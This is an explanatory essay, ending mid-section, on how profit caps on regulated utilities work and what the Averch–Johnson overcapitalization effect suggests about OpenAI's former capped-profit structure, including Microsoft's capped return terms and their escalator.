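# What profit caps on regulated utilities predict about AI developers with capped returns

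## How utility profits are capped, and how OpenAI capped its investors

A profit cap is a limit on what the owners of a company may earn from it. Governments have mainly capped the profits of public utilities, the companies that supply electricity, gas, water and telephone service. The practice is more than a century old in the United States, and economists have written extensively since the 1960s about how utilities respond to it. The AI industry has had one large profit cap, at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. From 2019 until October 2025, OpenAI limited what its investors and employees could earn and promised anything above the limit to a nonprofit.

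### Natural monopoly

If one company has run electricity lines down every street of a town, a rival that wanted the same customers would have to run a second set, and the town would pay for nearly twice as much wire to receive the same electricity. Economists call this kind of industry a natural monopoly, which Cornell's *Rate-of-Return Regulation* defined as an industry in which one firm can produce everything customers want at less cost than several firms could. But the owner of a single network can overcharge, because households cannot easily do without power and have nobody else to buy it from.

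A town can deal with this by owning the network itself, which is common for water in the United States. According to the Lincoln Institute of Land Policy's *Economic Regulation of Utility Infrastructure* (2024), private companies own much of the rest, and the usual approach has been to let them keep their monopolies while an independent public commission controls their prices. State and federal commissions share this work and still rely mainly on rate-of-return regulation, which sets a utility's prices so that it recovers its costs plus a permitted percentage return on its invested capital.

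An industry can stop being a natural monopoly, or turn out never to have been one. Cornell, who was a senior official at the US Federal Communications Commission, argued that rate-of-return regulation tends to shield companies like AT&T from competition. Most people then regarded AT&T, the telephone company, as a natural monopoly. In electricity, power stations now compete with one another in much of the country, but the local wires are still regulated, and the economists Joskow and Schmalensee (2024) discuss natural monopoly as the reason.

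### The rate case and the revenue formula

A utility that wants to raise its prices normally has to go through a rate case, a proceeding similar to a lawsuit. *Electricity Regulation in the US* (2018), a handbook from the Regulatory Assistance Project, lists the stages. The company files its proposed prices and its costs for a "test year", which may be a past year or a forecast one. Other parties, typically consumer advocates and large industrial customers, can intervene and demand documents. Expert witnesses testify, and members of the public can speak. The parties may settle. If they don't, they submit briefs and the commission issues an order, which parties that disagree can appeal.

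Much of the argument is about one number, the revenue requirement, which is the total that the utility may plan to collect from its customers in a year. (How to split that total between households and factories is a separate fight.) The formula appears in NARUC's *Ratemaking Fundamentals and Principles*, a text from the association of US utility regulators, and in words it is:

Revenue requirement = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (allowed return × rate base)

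Operating costs include fuel, wages and repairs. Depreciation is the yearly charge that gradually repays investors for plant as it wears out. The rate base is the invested capital on which the utility may earn a return. It is roughly what the company originally paid for the plant it is using, minus the depreciation it has already collected. The allowed return, written *s*, is the percentage that the commission lets the utility earn on the rate base.

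Take a made-up electricity company with a rate base of $1,000 million and an allowed return of 8%.

| Item | Amount per year |
| --- | --- |
| Operating costs | $300 million |
| Depreciation | $50 million |
| Taxes | $20 million |
| Allowed return (8% of $1,000 million) | $80 million |
| Revenue requirement | $450 million |

If the commission expects the company to sell 3 billion kilowatt-hours, it sets an average price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, and the company collects its $450 million.

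Only the $80 million is a return to the people who financed the company. The other items are passed through to customers, who repay what the company spends. *Cost-of-service regulation of electricity distribution services in the US* (Joskow and Schmalensee, 2025) draws the same basic division between allowable operating expenses and capital-related costs. This division matters a good deal for incentives. If the company in the example spends another $10 million a year on wages and the commission accepts the expense, customers pay $10 million more and investors gain nothing. If it instead adds $10 million of plant to the rate base, investors collect an extra $800,000 in the first year and a gradually shrinking amount each year the plant remains in use.

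The commission fixes the price, though, not the profit. NARUC's formula describes the return as "authorized (not guaranteed)". If a mild summer cuts sales to 2.9 billion kilowatt-hours while costs stay the same, revenue falls by $15 million. All of that comes out of the investors' $80 million, so the company earns 6.5% on its rate base instead of 8%. If sales hold up and the managers trim $10 million from operating costs, the company earns 9% until the next rate case brings prices back into line with costs. Economists call the time between price reviews regulatory lag. A utility's profit can therefore exceed the cap for a while, and can also fall short of it.

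### The cost of capital

Whether 8% is generous depends on what investors could earn elsewhere. The cost of capital, written *r*, is the return they require to supply money. Lenders require less than shareholders because a company has to pay its lenders first. If the example company raises half its money from lenders who require 5% and half from shareholders who require 9%, its cost of capital is the average, 7%.

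In principle, a commission should set *s* equal to *r*. Investors would then earn just enough to be willing to fund the network, and customers would pay no more than that. The encyclopedia article *Regulation and Rates for Electricity* defines the return on the rate base this way, as the weighted average cost of debt and equity. In practice, commissions usually aim at *r* or end up somewhat above it, for legal and practical reasons.

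The legal reasons come from two Supreme Court cases, which the Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure, a US policy group, summarizes. In *Bluefield Water Works* (1923), the court held that a utility is entitled to a chance to earn what investors get from other businesses with similar risks, but not unusually high gains. In *Hope Natural Gas* (1944), it held that regulators may use any formula as long as the end result is just and reasonable. A commission therefore risks an appeal if it sets the return clearly below the cost of capital.

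A lender's interest rate is in the contract, but the 9% that shareholders require is an estimate, and the expert witnesses for the company and for its customers will disagree about it. A commission therefore has some reason to err on the high side, and most commissioners would rather defend a return that is too high than one that is too low. If the commission allows 6% when the true cost of capital is 7%, every new power line loses money for the investors who pay for it, and the company will put off building for as long as it can. If it allows 8%, customers in the example overpay by $10 million a year, about 2% of their bills.

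A company whose allowed return on capital (*s*) is above its cost of capital (*r*) makes a small surplus on every dollar of capital it adds. Economists used this gap to derive the best-known prediction about regulated utilities, that they will use more capital than they need.

### OpenAI's capped-profit structure

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory with no shareholders, funded by donations. OpenAI (2024) reports that it received $137 million in cash, plus free or discounted computing from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. By 2019 its leaders had concluded that they would need on the order of $10 billion to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Donors would not give that much, but investors might provide it in exchange for a return.

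The compromise came in March 2019, when OpenAI (2019) announced OpenAI LP, a new for-profit that it called a "capped-profit" company. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, which employed most of the staff and took in the investors' money. Investors and employees held claims on its future profits, but each claim was capped at a level agreed in advance. The cap for the first investors was 100 times what they had put in. The residual, whatever remained after the company had paid these claims, belonged to the nonprofit.

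Several rules were meant to keep the nonprofit's board from favoring investors. Only a minority of board members could hold a financial stake in the company at one time. Members with a stake could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including any decision about paying investors. Investors and employees also signed agreements accepting that the mission came first, even if it cost them some or all of their money.

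By August 2024, according to Weiss's *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, the for-profit company was a limited liability company called OpenAI Global, which the nonprofit controlled through intermediate entities. Microsoft, which had committed billions of dollars, apparently held its profit rights directly, while employees and other investors held theirs through a holding company. The order of payment had not changed since 2019, with capped claims first and the nonprofit last.

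One of the two purposes OpenAI gave for the cap was to share the gains. In its 2019 announcement, OpenAI said it hoped most of the value it created would benefit everyone, and predicted that success would bring in "orders of magnitude" more than it would owe its investors and staff. If that had happened, nearly all of the money would have gone to the nonprofit.

The cap's other purpose was safety. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* explains that the company did not want an incentive to "capture value without bound" and so risk deploying something catastrophically dangerous. If a system would probably earn a fortune but might do enormous harm, an ordinary shareholder has a reason to push for its release, because they gain more the larger the fortune is. An investor who has already reached the cap gains nothing from the release, and so has no financial reason to push for it. The argument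 only works if the cap is binding, meaning low enough that the firm would otherwise pay out more. An investor who never expects to get near the cap has much the same incentives as an ordinary shareholder.

Utility commissions cap profits to keep bills down, and have always left the safety of gas mains and power lines to other rules. A utility's customers benefit from its cap through lower prices, whereas OpenAI remained free to charge what it liked, and the public was to benefit later from whatever the nonprofit did with the returns above the cap. OpenAI's cap was a term in private contracts, and no commission set or policed it.

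### The end of the cap

OpenAI's profit cap lasted about six and a half years. From December 2024, the company said that it could not raise the sums it now needed on unusual terms. In May 2025 it published a letter from its chief executive, Sam Altman, announcing that it would replace the capped-profit structure with a "normal capital structure where everyone has stock" (OpenAI, 2025). On October 28, 2025, the chair of its board reported in *Built to benefit everyone* that the change was complete (Taylor, 2025).

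The for-profit company is now a public benefit corporation, a US company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints and can replace the company's directors, but it gave up its claim to everything above the caps and now shares in gains from the first dollar, in proportion to its stock. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the stock when the change took effect, Microsoft roughly 27%, and other investors and current and former employees the remaining 47%. The Foundation also has a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

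OpenAI seems to have removed its caps entirely, though there is a little uncertainty. Weiss reads the October announcement as a sign that OpenAI had either removed the caps or changed their nature. Weiss also cites one commentator who says they are gone and a group of critics who complain that OpenAI has not disclosed the details of its current caps. But OpenAI says that all holders now own the same type of stock, which "participates proportionally" in any rise in the company's value. Stock of that kind leaves no room for a cap on what a particular investor can earn.

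No other leading developer appears to have capped its investors' returns, with the possible exception of Safe Superintelligence. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compared the legal structures of three developers in November 2026. Google's parent, Alphabet, is a conventional corporation. OpenAI is now a public benefit corporation, and so is Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect directors, but it doesn't limit payouts. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by lawyers for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, says the design was supposed to leave room for investors to make profits. Weiss adds that Elon Musk's xAI began as a benefit corporation, which also changes what directors must consider without limiting returns. Safe Superintelligence,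 the company of OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, advertises a business model insulated from short-term commercial pressure. Weiss thinks this may point to a structure similar to a cap, but is guessing from a slogan.

OpenAI is the only large example of an AI developer with capped returns, and its cap ended before it had built the AGI that the cap was designed for. Utilities offer a far longer record, and much of it is discouraging. Economists have found reasons to expect that companies under a profit cap will build too much, let their costs rise and inflate the capital on which they earn a return. A utility's customers pay for this. At a capped AI developer, the money would come out of the residual, the profit above the investors' cap, which was supposed to go to the public. Some of that money might buy computing power that makes the technology advance faster. Would a cap on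 an AI developer produce the same distortions, and would they be bad enough to defeat its purpose?

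## Kinds of profit cap, and the terms OpenAI set

Utility commissions limit what investors earn on their capital each year, whereas OpenAI limited the total that each investor could ever receive. The difference matters because a company under a cap can often earn more by enlarging the base, which is the amount the cap is a percentage or multiple of. There are at least five kinds of profit cap, which also differ in how long they last, who gets the money above the cap and who enforces it.

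| Limit on | Base | Period | Who gets the excess | Who enforces it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Return on capital | The rate base | Yearly, with prices reset at each rate case | Customers, through lower prices | A public commission |
| Margin | Revenue | A year, or an average of several | Customers, through lower prices or rebates | A government agency |
| Price | None (the limit is an amount per unit sold) | Several years | The company keeps whatever it earns under the limit | A public commission |
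| Dividends | The capital that shareholders paid in | Yearly | The company, unless the law sends it to customers | Legislation and the courts |
| Lifetime payout | The money an investor put in | The life of the claim | Whoever the contract names | The parties to the contract |

### One company under five caps

Suppose a company heats a city's buildings. Its shareholders have put in $1,000 million, and it has no debt. It sells 100 million units of heat a year at $5 each, spends $360 million (including depreciation and taxes) and makes a profit of $140 million, which is 14% of its capital and 28% of its revenue. For simplicity, assume that customers buy the same amount of heat at any price up to $5.

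If a commission limits the return on capital to 8%, the company can earn at most $80 million. The commission sets the price at $4.40, and customers save $60 million a year.

A margin cap limits profit as a share of revenue, and American health insurers work under a similar rule. If the cap is 20%, the company's $360 million of costs must be at least 80% of its revenue, so revenue can't exceed $450 million. The price falls to $4.50 and the profit to $90 million.

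Under a price cap, the regulator fixes the price for some years and lets the company keep what it saves. At $4.60, the company makes $100 million, or $110 million if it cuts its costs by $10 million.

A dividend cap, which Parliament imposed on many British gas companies in the nineteenth century, limits only what a company pays its shareholders. If the limit is 7% of the shareholders' capital, the company can still charge $5 and make $140 million, but it may pay out only $70 million. The other $70 million stays in the company, which the shareholders own, so the cap mostly delays their payment unless the law also makes the company share its surplus with customers.

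Now suppose that the shareholders' contract limits them to five times what they put in, or $5,000 million over the life of the company. The company charges $5, pays out all $140 million every year and reaches the limit in the thirty-sixth year. From then on, all the profit goes to whoever holds the residual. The cap never lowers the price customers pay, and for the first thirty-five years the shareholders collect the same amount as they would without it.

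The base determines how the company can earn more. Under the 8% limit on return, buying another $100 million of boilers lets it earn another $8 million a year. Under the margin cap, another $20 million of costs allows another $5 million of profit, even if the money buys nothing useful. Under the price cap, the company can earn more only by cutting costs or selling more. Under the dividend cap, it can issue $100 million of new shares and pay out another $7 million a year. Under the lifetime cap, investors who put in another $100 million can eventually receive another $500 million.

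OpenAI's cap was of the lifetime kind. It did not limit the company's prices, its yearly profit or its spending.

### Microsoft's claim

In 2019, OpenAI published little about its terms beyond the 100-times cap for its first investors. Most of the rest came out because Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued it in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its nonprofit mission. By the time a jury ruled against him in May 2026 (Fortune, 2026), the case had made many contracts, memos and depositions public. The contracts call the total payout that satisfies a holder's capped claim the "target redemption amount".

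Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers summarized Microsoft's deals in her January 2026 ruling that sent the case to trial (FindLaw, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*). In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion for the right to receive up to $20 billion. In March 2021 it invested another $2 billion, with a limit of $12 billion. In January 2023 it agreed to invest another $10 billion, with a limit of $60 billion that would start rising in 2025. The three limits total $92 billion, about 7 times the $13 billion invested. Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 included the same total, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). Microsoft invested another $750 million in late 2024, for which the judge mentioned no limit.

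The cap on Microsoft's first $1 billion was 20 times the investment, as rumored. A filing by Musk's lawyers gives the limit as 2,000%, which matches the judge's figure of $20 billion. A heading in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) puts the cap at $500 billion, but that figure comes from the same filing, which Heath quotes, and refers to OpenAI as a whole. In November 2018 Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told its chief executive, Satya Nadella, that returns under OpenAI's planned structure would stop at $500 billion, and Sam Altman said that anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. Musk's lawyers also alleged that Microsoft asked OpenAI to keep the 20-times multiple out of its public announcement.

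Is 7 times a lot? At the trial a lawyer for Musk, Steven Molo, remarked that $92 billion was "not bad". Nadella answered that Molo should also write down "zero" or "negative", an exchange that Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*, recorded. Nadella had a point, because an investor who may lose everything needs a high multiple just to break even on average. Suppose that an investor requires a return of *r* a year and expects to wait *T* years. The company will then pay the full capped amount with probability *p* and otherwise pay nothing. The lowest multiple the investor can accept is:

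M = (1 + r)^T / p

If *r* is 15% and *T* is ten years, the numerator is about 4. The investor can accept a 100-times cap if the chance of success is at least 4%, a 20-times cap if it is at least 20%, and a 6-times cap if it is at least 67%. OpenAI's multiples fell from 100 to 20 to 6 as its prospects improved, which is the direction the formula predicts. A utility's shareholders can accept 8% or 9% a year because they are nearly certain to get it.

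In a July 2019 email to Nadella and others, which GeekWire found among the court exhibits, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, doubted that the cap was "terribly constraining" or especially generous. Hood noted that only about one public company in ten was bigger than the cap. Hood also expected that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would make far more from selling cloud computing than it could ever collect on its capped investment. The cap applied only to Microsoft's share of OpenAI's profits, not to anything else Microsoft might earn from the relationship.

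### The other claims, and the order of payment

The Next Web's *The University of Michigan invested 20 million dollars in OpenAI* describes a trial exhibit that lists five of OpenAI's first investors, who invested before Microsoft. Khosla Ventures and Reid Hoffman's Aphorism Foundation put in $50 million each, the University of Michigan $20 million, a Y Combinator fund $10 million, and a trust of Paul Buchheit, the creator of Gmail, $3 million. Michigan's target was $2 billion, or 100 times its investment. This was the most it could collect under the contract, and the amount it would actually receive depended on OpenAI's profits. Several news outlets mistook the target for the value of the stake.

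Employees had contributed work rather than money, so their claims were capped at a dollar amount instead of a multiple of investment. Ithildin's *Musk v Altman 4:24-cv-04722*, an anonymous digest of the court docket, gives a target of $150 billion for Aestas, the company through which employees held their units. Its anonymity makes it a weak source, but it agrees with the judge's ruling on all of Microsoft's terms and cites a pretrial statement for the Aestas figure. If the figure is correct, Aestas held more than half of all the capped claims.

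Employees were also far from their limit. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board had fired Altman, Microsoft was preparing to hire the staff. According to Heath, OpenAI's chief operating officer estimated that paying employees for their equity would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion including the vested shares of the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. Even the higher figure is less than a fifth of $150 billion, though it may leave out units that former employees still held.

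The nonprofit had its own capped claim, separate from the residual. In 2019 it had moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into the new company, according to the ruling on FindLaw. The 2023 agreement valued that property at $60.8 million and gave the nonprofit a target of $6.08 billion, again 100 times the value contributed. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, pointed out that Microsoft's target was 15 times larger and asked whether Microsoft's contribution had been that much more important. Every extra $1 million in the property's valuation would have raised the nonprofit's target by $100 million. The target would have been $13.7 billion if the property had been valued at $137 million, the amount donors had given in cash.

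| Holder | Contribution | Target in January 2023 | Multiple |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First-round investors | $133 million | $13.3 billion | 100 |
| Microsoft, 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
| Microsoft, 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
| Microsoft, 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion | 6 |
| Employees' vehicle | Work | $150 billion | None |
| Nonprofit | Property valued at $60.8 million | $6.08 billion | 100 |
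| Sum | | $261.4 billion | |

The first row assumes that the other four investors had the same multiple as Michigan. The table's sum matches the $261 billion that Musk's lawyers said in their filing was due to outside investors, but only if it includes the employees and the nonprofit. Schizer told the jury that the total was $275 billion. The other $14 billion may belong to investors missing from the table. Both totals are consistent with testimony from OpenAI's corporate witness, who put the limit set in 2019 at "north of $250 billion". Microsoft and the first round accounted for only about $33 billion at that point, so most of the room under the limit was presumably for employees and later investors.

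Michigan and the other early investors were to be paid before Microsoft, according to Particle's *Court Filing Shows Michigan’s Early $20 Million OpenAI Bet Targeted $2 Billion*, a summary of press reports on the exhibit. M.G. Siegler, who writes the technology newsletter Spyglass, says Microsoft was entitled to 75% of profits until it had recovered its investment and 49% after that. Musk's lawyers also gave Microsoft's share as 49%, and the nonprofit's as 2%, which leaves 49% for employees and anyone else with an unpaid claim. On these percentages, OpenAI would have had to distribute about $180 billion, on top of whatever the early investors took first, before Microsoft received $92 billion.

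Sacra's *OpenAI capped-profit compensation model*, a short company profile, puts employees ahead of Microsoft as well. This is hard to reconcile with the percentages, because Microsoft would then have had to wait behind a $150 billion claim. It is also unclear whether the early investors had priority for their whole target or only for the money they put in. Nobody disputes that the residual came last.

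No regulator enforced these terms. The nonprofit's board controlled the company and was supposed to protect the residual, but it could not change the structure alone. Under the 2019 partnership agreement, "Major Decisions" such as restructuring the company or distributing money to partners required approval from a majority of the limited partners, weighted by how much they had contributed. Microsoft had contributed 85%, which GeekWire describes as an effective veto. So any change to the cap needed the consent of Microsoft, the largest investor subject to it, and the nonprofit relied on Microsoft for money and computing power.

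### When a cap binds

Let *V* be everything that the company will ever distribute, and *C* the sum of all the capped claims. Then:

Capped holders receive min(V, C)

Residual = max(V − C, 0)

The capped holders get the smaller of *V* and *C*, and the residual is whatever remains. If *C* is Schizer's $275 billion and OpenAI distributed $200 billion over its life, the capped holders would take all of it. If it distributed $400 billion, they would take $275 billion and leave a residual of $125 billion. The nonprofit would receive that residual in addition to the $6 billion it was due as a capped holder. At $1 trillion, the residual would be $725 billion. Each extra dollar of profit goes to the capped holders until *V* reaches *C*, and to the nonprofit after that.

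A cap changes incentives only if it binds, which is easy to check for the heating company. Without a cap, the company would earn 14%, so a limit of 8% binds and a limit of 16% would make no difference. Nobody knows what *V* will be for a young AI developer. The cap binds in some possible futures and not in others, so its effect on a decision depends on which of those futures the decision would change.

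Suppose someone in 2019 thought OpenAI had a 90% chance of distributing nothing, a 9% chance of distributing $100 billion and a 1% chance of distributing $10 trillion. With *C* at $250 billion, the cap has only a 1% chance of binding. But the expected value of *V* is $109 billion, and $97.5 billion of that belongs to the residual. People who take the $10 trillion outcome seriously will therefore think that investors under this cap have given up about nine-tenths of the company's expected value, while people who dismiss it will think they have given up nothing. Hood's email reads as though its author dismissed that outcome, while OpenAI's leaders at least talked as though they took it seriously. This difference may partly explain how OpenAI could raise money under a cap, since investors who didn't believe in the largest outcomes had no reason to demand compensation for giving them up.

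If a new product raises *V* from $50 billion to $60 billion, the capped holders collect the whole $10 billion, and Microsoft acted on that incentive. Mira Murati, then an OpenAI vice president, testified that Altman had described a $100 million revenue goal for 2022 as important for keeping Microsoft's investment coming. OpenAI expanded its sales team in response. Any restraint from the cap would have come much later, when investors could see that they were nearing their targets.

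### How the escalator changed the cap

The yearly return allowed by a fixed multiple depends on when investors are paid. Six times an investment after five years is 43% a year. After thirty years it is 6% a year, less than shareholders in a safe utility would normally accept. An investor who expects a long wait will therefore want either a very high multiple or an escalator, a clause that raises the cap by a set percentage each year until the company has paid the capped amount.

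Microsoft's 2023 deal had an escalator of 20% a year, starting in January 2025, and the targets rose with inflation as well. Leave inflation aside and assume that the first increase came at once, two years after Microsoft invested. If OpenAI paid the whole claim in one go after *T* years (two or more), then:

Multiple = 6 × 1.2^(T−1) = 5 × 1.2^T

Yearly return = 1.2 × 5^(1/T) − 1

As *T* grows, 5^(1/T) gets closer to 1 and the yearly return gets closer to 20%.

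| Years until payment | Return without escalator | Target with escalator | Return with escalator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 43% a year | $124 billion | 66% a year |
| 10 | 20% a year | $310 billion | 41% a year |
| 20 | 9% a year | $1.9 trillion | 30% a year |
| 30 | 6% a year | $11.9 trillion | 27% a year |

Over a long wait, then, the lifetime cap becomes close to a utility's allowed return, but at 20% a year instead of 8%. It is more generous than that comparison suggests, because a utility earns its return on the money investors put in, while Microsoft's 20% applied to six times what it had invested. Microsoft's cap started at $60 billion and began compounding two years later. The first increase was $12 billion, more than the $10 billion Microsoft had invested. At a plain 20% return, that $10 billion would take ten years to grow to $62 billion, about where Microsoft's cap started.

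The escalator also lowers the chance of success that an investor needs. An investor who requires 15% a year over ten years needs about a two-in-three chance under a fixed 6-times cap. With the escalator, the target after ten years is 31 times the investment, and a 13% chance is enough. By January 2023 ChatGPT had been a hit for two months, so Microsoft probably thought OpenAI's chances were better than that. The higher target benefits an investor only if the company can eventually pay it.

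It is unclear how many of the claims rose this way. In the judge's ruling, the 20% applies to the $60 billion from 2023. Luciano-Adams describes a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board in which it applies to the whole $92 billion, and Schizer spoke of increases for investors in general. By January 2033, the total of all capped claims would have grown from $275 billion to about $525 billion if only the $60 billion rose, or to $1.4 trillion if every claim did.

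On any reading, the increases came at the expense of the residual, as Schizer told the jury. Suppose OpenAI was going to distribute $500 billion in total and every claim rose by 20% a year. With the original targets, the residual would have been $225 billion. The fourth increase, in January 2028, would have taken the claims past $500 billion. If OpenAI had paid nobody by then, the delay alone would have reduced the residual to zero, even if the company had lost no value.

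The nonprofit could best protect itself by having the company pay its investors quickly, since the increases stopped once a holder had received the full target. But OpenAI had no profits to pay them with. It was still losing about $14 billion a year in 2026, according to The Next Web. By then the increases no longer mattered, because OpenAI had replaced the capped claims with ordinary stock in October 2025, less than a year after the increases began.

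## Overinvestment in capital: the Averch–Johnson effect

In 1962 the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson used a model to predict that a company under rate-of-return regulation would overcapitalize, meaning it would use more capital than it needs to produce its output at the lowest cost. Economists call this the Averch–Johnson effect. It depends on the gap between the allowed return, *s*, and the cost of capital, *r*, which gives shareholders a reason to want a large rate base.

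### Buying a service or building a plant

Suppose an electricity company needs backup power. It can buy the service from another firm for $10 million a year, or build a $100 million plant that costs $4 million a year to run. Investors require a 7% return, and the commission allows 10%. The example leaves out depreciation and taxes.

| Per year | Buy | Build |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operating costs | $10 million | $4 million |
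| Return that investors require (7%) | None | $7 million |
| True cost | $10 million | $11 million |
| Allowed return above that (3%) | None | $3 million |
| What customers pay | $10 million | $14 million |

Buying the service costs $1 million a year less than building the plant. But shareholders gain $3 million a year if the company builds and nothing if it buys. If it builds, customers pay $4 million a year more for the same backup power. Shareholders receive $3 million of that, and the other $1 million is waste.

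Shareholders would gain even more from a more expensive plant, with a $150 million plant bringing them $4.5 million a year. If the commission allowed a return of only 7%, they would have no preference between the options. At 6%, they would avoid building even when it was cheaper. For instance, the true cost of an $80 million plant would be $9.6 million a year, but shareholders would lose $800,000 a year on it.

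Only the commission stops this company from building one plant after another, whereas in Averch and Johnson's model customer demand limits how much a company builds.

### The model

The company in the model uses capital, *K*, measured in dollars, and labor, *L*, which stands for every input that doesn't go into the rate base. It pays a wage *w* for labor, and its revenue, R(K, L), depends on how much it can produce and sell with the two inputs. Its problem is to:

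Maximize R(K, L) − wL − rK

subject to (R(K, L) − wL) / K ≤ s, where s > r

The first line is the shareholders' gain after the company has paid for its labor and given investors the return they require. The second line is the cap, which limits the money left after operating costs to *s* percent of the capital.

If the cap binds, R − wL equals sK. Putting that into the first line gives:

Profit = (s − r)K

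So the company does best by holding as much capital as it can while still earning *s* on all of it. It doesn't waste labor, because a dollar spent on an unneeded worker could have supported more capital. But it keeps adding capital past the point where an ordinary monopoly would stop, even though the last dollars of capital bring in less than investors charge for them. The profit on its earlier capital makes up the difference.

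The formal solution shows how far the company goes. Let λ be the extra profit it would make if the commission let it keep one more dollar than the cap allows. When the cap binds, λ is between 0 and 1. It is less than 1 because the company can collect the extra dollar only by charging more and selling less, and it then has a use for less capital. The company's problem becomes one of maximizing:

R − wL − rK − λ(R − wL − sK)

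At the best choice, a little more labor makes no difference to this total, and neither does a little more capital. Write R_L for the revenue that one more unit of labor brings in, and R_K for the revenue from one more dollar of capital. For labor:

(1 − λ)(R_L − w) = 0, so R_L = w

The company hires until the last worker brings in exactly their wage, as any profitable company would. For capital:

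(1 − λ)R_K − r + λs = 0, so R_K = r − λ(s − r) / (1 − λ)

The second term is positive, so R_K is less than *r*. Dividing one condition by the other gives the ratio of what the two inputs add to output:

R_K / R_L = [r − λ(s − r) / (1 − λ)] / w < r / w

A company that minimized the cost of its output would make this ratio equal to r / w. The capped company uses capital beyond that point, where labor would have done the same work for less.

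If *r* is 7%, *s* is 10% and λ is 0.4, then R_K is 5%. The company chooses its equipment as though investors charged 5%, although they still charge 7%. Each dollar of capital allows the company to earn another 10 cents a year from customers, so it treats capital as cheaper than it is. Spending on labor doesn't raise the profit it is allowed, so it counts labor at its true price.

### A tighter cap makes the distortion worse

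A company whose cap is too high to bind minimizes its costs, because it keeps whatever it saves. The distortion begins when the cap starts to bind, and it grows as the commission lowers *s* toward *r*. *The Averch-Johnson Effect*, a set of lecture notes from City, University of London, includes the opposite belief, that the distortion shrinks as *s* approaches *r*, among several common misconceptions about the model.

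For example, suppose that revenue R is K^0.3 × L^0.4, in suitable units, and that doubling both inputs doubles output. The labor condition then makes wages 40% of revenue, so the cap requires that 0.6R = sK. Since R_K is 0.3R / K, it equals half of s. If r is 7%, the company would earn a 14% return on capital without the cap.

| Allowed return | Cost of capital as the company sees it | Extra capital per worker | Extra cost per unit | Price compared with no cap |
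| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14% | 7% | None | None | Same |
| 12% | 6% | 17% | 0.3% | 6% lower |
| 10% | 5% | 40% | 1.4% | 13% lower |
| 8% | 4% | 75% | 4.0% | 21% lower |
| Just above 7% | 3.5% | 100% | 6.1% | 26% lower |

The third and fourth columns compare the company with the cheapest way of producing the same output. At an allowed return of 10%, it uses 40% more capital per worker than that method would, but this raises its costs by only 1.4% because the extra capital replaces some labor. Its customers pay 13% less than they would pay an uncapped monopoly. Under these assumptions, the cap is well worth having despite the distortion. Other revenue functions would give different numbers, but the waste is usually much smaller than the excess capital.

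If *s* equals *r*, the company earns nothing extra whatever it does, so it has no reason to overinvest, but also no reason to keep its costs down.

The same lecture notes also show that a capped company doesn't always produce more than an uncapped monopoly or use more capital per worker. It does produce more in the table, but in general it may hire so much less labor that it produces less. The model only implies that it uses more capital per worker than the cheapest method for its own output, and the two companies will usually produce different amounts. This makes the effect hard to test, because an economist needs to know what the cheapest method would have been, and comparing capped companies with uncapped ones doesn't show that.

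### What the model assumes

The company can overinvest this way only if it has market power. In the backup-power example, customers paid $14 million for something that another firm would supply for $10 million. If they could have bought from a rival that used the cheaper method, the company would have lost them.

The effect also requires that the cap binds, that *s* is above *r*, and that the company can substitute capital for other inputs. An electricity company, for example, can build a power station instead of buying power, or spend more on an efficient boiler to save fuel. If there were only one way to do the job, the cap could not distort the company's choice of inputs.

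Averch and Johnson also assumed that the commission enforces the cap continuously and lets all capital into the rate base. In practice, regulatory lag lets a company earn more than *s* between rate cases. Commissions can also refuse to let a company charge customers for a plant, although *Disallowances and overcapitalization in the U.S. electric utility industry* argues on theoretical grounds that such refusals sometimes increase overcapitalization.

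For some years economists disagreed about whether the effect follows from the model. A later theoretical paper, *Reexamination of the A-J effect*, seems to settle this by giving four necessary and sufficient conditions for the effect in a more general version of the model. These conditions are weaker than those in earlier work.

### Useless equipment

Overcapitalization is different from buying things that have no use, though people often call both "gold plating." The $100 million plant in the example does provide backup power, but it is a more expensive way to get it.

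The company in the model would not normally buy useless equipment. Useful and useless capital both enlarge the base on which it may earn *s*, but useful capital also increases output, which helps bring in the revenue. The City lecture notes describe an exception. If customers will buy more only at a much lower price, extra output reduces revenue, so the company would rather have capital that produces nothing, which raises the permitted profit without forcing down the price. A capped monopoly can operate where extra output reduces revenue, although an uncapped one never does. Household demand for electricity responds only weakly to price, so the exception may matter in practice.

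The waste is also larger. If the electricity company spends $100 million on spare transformers and leaves them in a warehouse, shareholders gain the same $3 million a year as they did from the plant, but the waste is $7 million a year instead of $1 million. But an auditor can find a warehouse of idle transformers much more easily than a plant that works well and costs 10% too much.

### The power station tests of the 1970s

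Economists first tested the effect on power stations, where the main alternative to capital is fuel. A better boiler costs more but burns less coal. By comparing what stations spent on equipment and fuel with what they produced, economists could try to estimate whether the last dollar spent on equipment had saved a dollar's worth of fuel.

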